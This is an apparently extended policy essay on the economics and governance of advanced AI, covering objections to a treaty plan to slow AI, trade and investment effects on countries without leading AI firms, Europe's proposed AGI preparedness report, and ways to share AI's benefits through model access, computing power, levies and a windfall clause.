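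Plan A is meant to slow AI development, but its economic model projects that world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with limits on AI and robots. That is 70 percent a year, with the economy doubling every 16 months. RAND's median simulation for autonomous AI gives annual growth of 4.6 percent. Plan A's figure depends on its model's assumptions, but if it is even roughly right, finance ministries would still have to plan for explosive growth under a treaty. They would have a few more years to do it and a clearer idea of when the growth would begin.

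### Objections to Plan A

When the AI Futures Project presented the plan online, one of several objections from readers was that somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make it pointless to inspect large data centres. The reader who raised this wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States restricted knowledge of military radar. A reply defending the plan was that Plan A already tries to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another reader pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem, because if both governments knew the algorithm, neither could be sure that the other was not secretly running it.

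Resolving this disagreement requires knowing how much progress depends on chips. One participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress needs large amounts of computing power. If that is right, small laboratories are unlikely to find a shortcut. The evidence on whether chips limit the feedback loop is weak, so this question also remains open.

Other readers would restrict chips and let algorithms improve. One of them thinks heavy limits on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This version has the advantage that chips are easier to verify than ideas, but it would hurt chip makers and slow the use of AI throughout the economy. The plan also describes a much longer halt, called Plan S. In one of the replies, the writer concedes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

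Plan A could make a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. According to one reader, Plan A expects the treaty to fall apart eventually and aims to get safety research ahead before then. Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing. If researchers could have tripled the efficiency of algorithms each year and the treaty prevented it for five years, countries could gain up to a 243-fold improvement once the treaty ended and apply it immediately to far more chips than exist today. Limiting both chips and algorithms would make that jump smaller but also slow growth.

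The political objections may be the hardest to answer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that politicians see AI and competition with China as separate matters, and doubts that they will accept a theory about superintelligence by 2028. The reader also thinks a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty would be more likely to take over the AI companies, a simpler idea to sell to voters. Public ownership could make verification easier, since officials would control the data centres directly, but it would also give control of the technology to the governments with the most to gain from cheating.

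## Countries without leading AI companies: Europe's options and proposals to share the gains

Most countries have no leading AI company and would not be party to a deal between the United States and China. Fast growth in either country would still affect them through trade, investment and the price of computing power. Their governments can try to depend less on foreign AI, or they can bargain for a share of the gains. A group of researchers has urged the European Union to plan for the first option.

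### Cheaper imports, fewer exports

When AI makes software, design work or medical advice cheaper to produce in one country, customers elsewhere pay less for these services, but the same AI competes with what those customers sell. Suppose a country spends 6 percent of its income on imported services and earns 8 percent by exporting services such as call centres and bookkeeping. If AI halves the price of the imports, the country saves 3 percent of its income. If AI also replaces half of its exports, the country loses 4 percent. Overall, it is 1 percent poorer if the displaced workers find no other work, and 1 percent richer if they find work at half their old pay.

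*AI meets trade*, a study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates such effects with a model of many countries and industries. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. After ten years, income per person is between 1 and almost 10 percent higher than it would be without AI. Countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit from cheaper imports and from knowledge that spreads across borders, but they need to use AI at home to stay competitive in the industries it affects most. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), attributes the differences between countries to how much of the economy AI can affect, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the data and technology.

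Rich countries have a head start in using AI. Anthropic (2025) found that people in Singapore used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's population, and that use rises strongly with national income. In countries that use Claude less, people are more likely to hand over whole tasks than to work through them with the model. These figures cover only one company's customers, so they may understate AI use in countries where people prefer other models.

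The danger is greatest for countries that have grown by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains these countries have made from world trade over half a century. Technology that saves labour makes low wages less of an advantage, and technology that saves resources lowers demand for the raw materials that other poor countries export. When the best product takes nearly all the sales in a market, the rich countries where the leading companies are based benefit most. Economists used to advise poor countries to start with simple manufacturing and move up to more advanced industries, but that advice fails if machines do the simple work more cheaply.

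### Where the investment goes

AI can also hurt a country by drawing investors away. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study, simulates a world of 17 regions with automation made ten times faster. Each year, firms decide whether to switch to production methods that need more capital and less labour, and investors can move their money to any region. In the main scenario, owners of capital receive 60 percent of US income by 2060, up from about 34 percent today.

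A firm's decision to automate depends on wages and interest rates. Suppose an automated system costs $100,000 and loses 10 percent of its value each year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, it costs $15,000 a year in interest and lost value, so it is worth buying to replace a worker who earns $18,000 but not one who earns $6,000. If a boom elsewhere pushes the interest rate up to 10 percent, the system costs $20,000 a year and the firm keeps both workers. Fast automation in rich countries can therefore delay automation in poorer ones.

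In the simulation, US output in 2050 is 71 percent higher than it would be with ordinary automation, but world output hardly changes, so other regions together produce less than they otherwise would. If the United States would have produced 15 percent of world output that year, the rest of the world produces about an eighth less. China does not switch to the new methods until 2046. World output rises noticeably only after the middle of the century.

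In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) ran an updated version of the model up to 2100, using the United Nations' latest population forecasts.

| In 2100 | Ordinary automation | Tenfold automation |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world output | 14.4 percent | 25.3 percent |
| Chinese share of world output | 14.9 percent | 16.9 percent |
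| Sub-Saharan African income per person, compared with the US | 4.6 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Real return on capital | 1.6 percent | 6.1 percent |

In 2017, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was 5.9 percent of the US level. A fall to 1.6 percent does not by itself mean that Africans become poorer, because part of the fall comes from Americans becoming richer. Based on the figures in the table, sub-Saharan Africa would produce more with tenfold automation than without it only if it made the world economy roughly two-thirds larger.

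These results leave out the trade effects, such as cheaper imports or lost call-centre work, because the model contains only one product. The model also assumes that automation needs a lot of capital wherever firms adopt it. A firm in Nairobi that rents AI for a few dollars a day needs very little capital, so office work there could change much sooner than the model predicts. The predicted American lead depends partly on the assumption that the United States stays technologically ahead of China all century.

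### Taxing companies that can leave

A government that loses tax revenue as wages and exports fall will look for other things to tax. Benzell and Ye modelled a payment of $5,000 a year to every American adult. When the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund the payment, firms that relied on AI moved abroad and every group ended up worse off. Funding it with income or consumption taxes lowered output by only 2 to 3 percent by 2050. A small country has even less power to keep such firms, so it has more reason to tax consumption or agree on tax rates with its neighbours.

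Many countries also have no AI chips to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxes on AI use, adopts the terms "Compute North" for countries that host the chips and "Compute South" for those that rent them. A host country can tax the chips, regulate them or cut off foreign customers, while a renting country can only tax what its own residents buy, which raises the price they pay.

### Why Europe's plans may be too small

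The European Union is rich enough to build its own AI industry but has not produced a leading company. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) examined whether the EU is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. RAND's European branch and CFG, the think tank behind the five-scenario study, first published it in December 2025, and it appeared again in May 2026.

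They conclude that Europe is unprepared. Its best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and it had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and 6 percent of the venture capital invested in AI. Even a constant delay would become more serious if AI sped up its own development, because a company nine months behind is twice as far behind in ability when progress is twice as fast.

Negele and colleagues think Europe's AI plans are too small. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise 200 billion euros, but only about 7 billion of that is new public money. The EU also wants up to five very large data centres by 2027 or 2028, with about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have over a million by the end of 2025. Several departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive, share responsibility for the plans with 27 national governments. All 27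 must agree on decisions about taxes and the EU budget, and Hungary once used this rule to hold up 18 billion euros of aid to Ukraine.

Europe's strongest bargaining tool may be ASML, a Dutch firm that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. But ASML relies heavily on American technology and staff, notably in its Cymer division, so the US government has a say in who gets the machines. If Europe refused to supply American partners, it could lose US military protection and cloud services, and tighter limits on exports to China would invite retaliation.

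Europe's other tool is its market of about 440 million people. AI companies want access to it, and the EU has traded access for concessions before, as when Switzerland had to accept the free movement of people. The strength of this tool depends on the relative size of Europe's market. Suppose the United States starts with 26 percent of world output and the EU with 17 percent, and everyone outside the United States grows by 2 percent a year.

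| Yearly US growth | EU share of world output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 17 percent |
| 4.6 percent | 16 percent |
| 15 percent | 11 percent |
| 30 percent | 5 percent |

The European economy grows by 22 percent in every row, so Europeans are no poorer in the last row than in the first. But in the last row, an American company would lose much less by leaving Europe. If the EU wants long-term guarantees of access to AI, it should negotiate them before a boom.

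### A Draghi report for AGI

Negele and colleagues propose a report rather than a list of policies. The Commission's president would order this "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone of similar standing to Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, would lead a small team and deliver the report within six months. The team would include people who work at leading AI companies, and the leader could offer several times the normal EU salary to attract them. National leaders would then discuss the results at a special meeting.

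The report would first address how Europe can profit from AGI without giving other countries the power to coerce it. Negele and colleagues suggest sorting uses of AI by how much control Europe needs over them. Armed forces, intelligence services and vital infrastructure probably need systems that Europe controls fully. For less sensitive work, a foreign supplier may be enough if it can guarantee uninterrupted service. This sorting would determine how many data centres Europe needs and whether it should build leading models, alone or with partners such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Complete independence would be slow and expensive to achieve, and could leave Europe with worse technology than it could have bought.

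The report's second subject would be how institutions and societies can cope with rapid change. EU laws often take years to pass, so governments would need a faster procedure and a rule for when to use it. Possible triggers include AI that can work unaided on month-long tasks and evidence of widespread job losses. The team would also study what could replace taxes on wages and how citizens can keep political influence if the economy needs less of their labour. It would have to prepare for AGI arriving suddenly and explain how to avoid wasting money if AGI comes late.

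The third question is how Europe can make the world more stable. It could help the United States and China talk to each other, or develop equipment that checks what AI chips are doing, which both governments might accept even if they don't trust each other. Europe would also have to choose a goal, such as a single international AI project, a global pause once risks pass a set level, or many projects under a common regulator. Negele and colleagues ask how the world should share the economic benefits but leave the answer to the report.

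### Would another report help?

Draghi's report is a discouraging precedent. A year after it came out, the EU had fully carried out 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, or about 11 percent. At that pace, the rest would take about eight more years.

Negele and colleagues reply that mistakes would be very expensive. Hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if companies found a different way to build AI. Economic, military and social policy also affect one another, so separate plans may conflict. And the Draghi report did change how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness, even where they didn't follow its advice.

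These are good reasons to study the largest and least reversible decisions first, but weaker reasons to delay hiring experts or improving cyber defence. CFG's scenario study found both measures useful in every future it considered, so Europe could start on them while the team works. The six-month deadline also matters because the evidence quickly becomes outdated. Negele and colleagues finished their review in November 2025, before the measurements of 2026 suggested that AI had begun to speed up research inside AI companies.

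### Sharing access to models

Countries much poorer than Europe cannot expect to build leading AI models. Several proposals would instead give them a share of what others build, known as benefit sharing. The cheapest option is to share access to finished models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a body that would buy or develop AI with money from member states and development programmes. It would adapt the AI to local needs, such as farming advice in a language that companies neglect, and set prices that poorer users could afford.

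*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for a group of allied countries to share a model. The group could keep the model on its own computers and let users abroad connect to it over the internet. Or it could give a copy to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users.

The leading country might agree because foreign users are possible customers who might otherwise turn to a rival's AI. Negele and colleagues note that the United States already treats the spread of American AI as a strategic interest. The security risk depends on who holds the model. If the owner keeps the model, it can watch for attacks and block a user, but it can also cut off a whole country in a dispute. Once a licensed organisation has its own copy, thieves can steal it from there too, and anyone who gets the file may be able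 to train the safeguards out of it.

### Sharing computing power

A country with its own chips can run any model it can obtain, and can keep doing so if a foreign supplier withdraws. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) calls for more investment in AI infrastructure around the world, with loans and technical help. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a "CERN for AI", in which countries share the cost of one large computing centre. For example, if 100,000 chips with buildings and power cost $5 billion, twenty countries could each pay $250 million for a twentieth of the computing time.

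The member states pay in this arrangement, and rich ones might pay more than their share. A country that makes chips would gain sales. It could also demand inspections, which would help to enforce the kind of treaty that the United States and China would need. But the same chips that analyse crop diseases can help to design weapons, and a government can seize a data centre in its territory. Chips abroad are therefore harder to control than a model that users reach over the internet. Putting the data centre in a country that all members trust would reduce the danger, but members would then depend on the host.

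### Sharing money

Taxes and profits are the third thing a leading country could share. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that countries other than the one where an AI company has its headquarters also have a claim on its profits, because writers, users, miners and public researchers in many places helped to create them. It lists possible remedies, including withholding taxes, royalties, international funds and formulary allocation, which divides a company's profit among countries by a formula. Suppose a company makes a profit of $50 billion and a country accounts for 4 percent of its sales. Under a formula based on sales, the country could tax $2 billion of the profit, and a 20 percent tax would bring in $400 million.

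Sharing money carries the least direct security risk because it gives nobody a dangerous model, although a hostile government could spend it on weapons. But money is hard to obtain, since the leading country gives up revenue and gets no customers or inspections in return. The 2024 paper on computing power makes the moral argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should get some of the benefit. It adds that many international agreements are closer to exchanges. For example, under the Nagoya Protocol, users of genetic material share benefits with the countries that supply it. Poorer countries could offer minerals, energy or data in return, or agree not to host secret data centres.

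### The windfall clause

In an early proposal from 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford suggested that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a binding promise made in advance to give away part of their profits if these became enormous. A company would owe little or nothing until its profits reached a set share of world output, and a rising share of its profits after that. With a threshold of 1 percent, it would start to pay once its profits reached about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

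Because the threshold was high, signing the promise cost almost nothing, and people could agree to it before they knew which company would win. But the clause was voluntary, and no leading AI company is known to have signed one. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it. OpenAI's history suggests that such limits can disappear even before a company becomes that rich. It once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

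The idea continues as a proposed Windfall Trust for all living people, which *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* credits to O'Keefe and colleagues. The trust would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to purposes that benefit the whole world. An organisation of that name now publishes briefings on the economics of AI, but it has no AI returns to distribute.

### What a levy would raise

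A levy could start sooner if it did not depend on giant profits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites an estimate that the five largest cloud companies will invest $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. A much larger base would be the extra output in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which output is 32 percent higher by 2030. For a US economy of $29 trillion, that is an extra $9.3 trillion a year. The table assumes a levy of 5 percent, no change in behaviour, no administrative costs and a world population of 8.2 billion.

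| What the levy applies to | Money raised | For each person in the world | If only the poorest billion receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' investment in 2026 | $38 billion | $5 | $38 |
| Cloud companies' investment in 2027 | $55 billion | $7 | $55 |
| Extra US output in 2030, extreme scenario | $464 billion | $57 | $464 |

Even the largest levy would pay each person less than $5 a month if everyone received it. Extending the $15,000 guarantee from the United States example to the whole world would cost about $123 trillion a year, roughly all of today's world output. An international levy therefore cannot replace national benefits. It could do much more if it paid only the poorest people, since a payment of $464 is more than five months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

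A levy on investment would also raise the cost of every new data centre, including those in poorer countries. A tax on profits would avoid this, but it would bring in little revenue while companies spend most of their income on expansion.

### Objections to benefit sharing

The leading country may refuse to pay. A levy of $464 billion would take about 1.2 percent of the larger US economy, but it would be about seven times what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2024, before the Trump administration's cuts. Voters who had just lost their jobs to AI would probably want the money spent at home. Access to models is easier to win because it costs the leader less and brings in customers, so a poorer country might ask for access first and for money only as part of a wider treaty.

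Sharing can also deepen dependence. A hospital system built around a donated model stops working if the donor withdraws it. Even allies face this risk. A Biden administration rule, since revoked, would have limited how many advanced AI chips 18 of the EU's 27 members could buy. Recipients also become dependent on money that a foreign legislature has to approve every year. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would be safer because it could keep paying out after political support for sharing ended, provided that the companies' home country could not freeze it.

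Some people expect open models to spread the gains without any agreement to share them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) partly supports this view. A company that gives its model away keeps less of the wealth the model creates, because users do not have to pay for it. But users still need chips and money, and shortages of both limit how well open developers can compete with the biggest laboratories.

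Falling costs make open models more useful to poorer countries than they were in 2023. If the cost of running AI at a fixed level falls 3.2-fold a year, as Tadepalli found on a science test, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $10 in two years. By then the leaders will have better systems, so open models may raise living standards everywhere without closing the gap between countries. Open models also carry a greater security risk than the other ways of sharing, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But that also makes them useful to a government that worries about being cut off. It could buy the best service from abroad and keep an open model ready on a few thousand chips at home for its hospitals and tax office.
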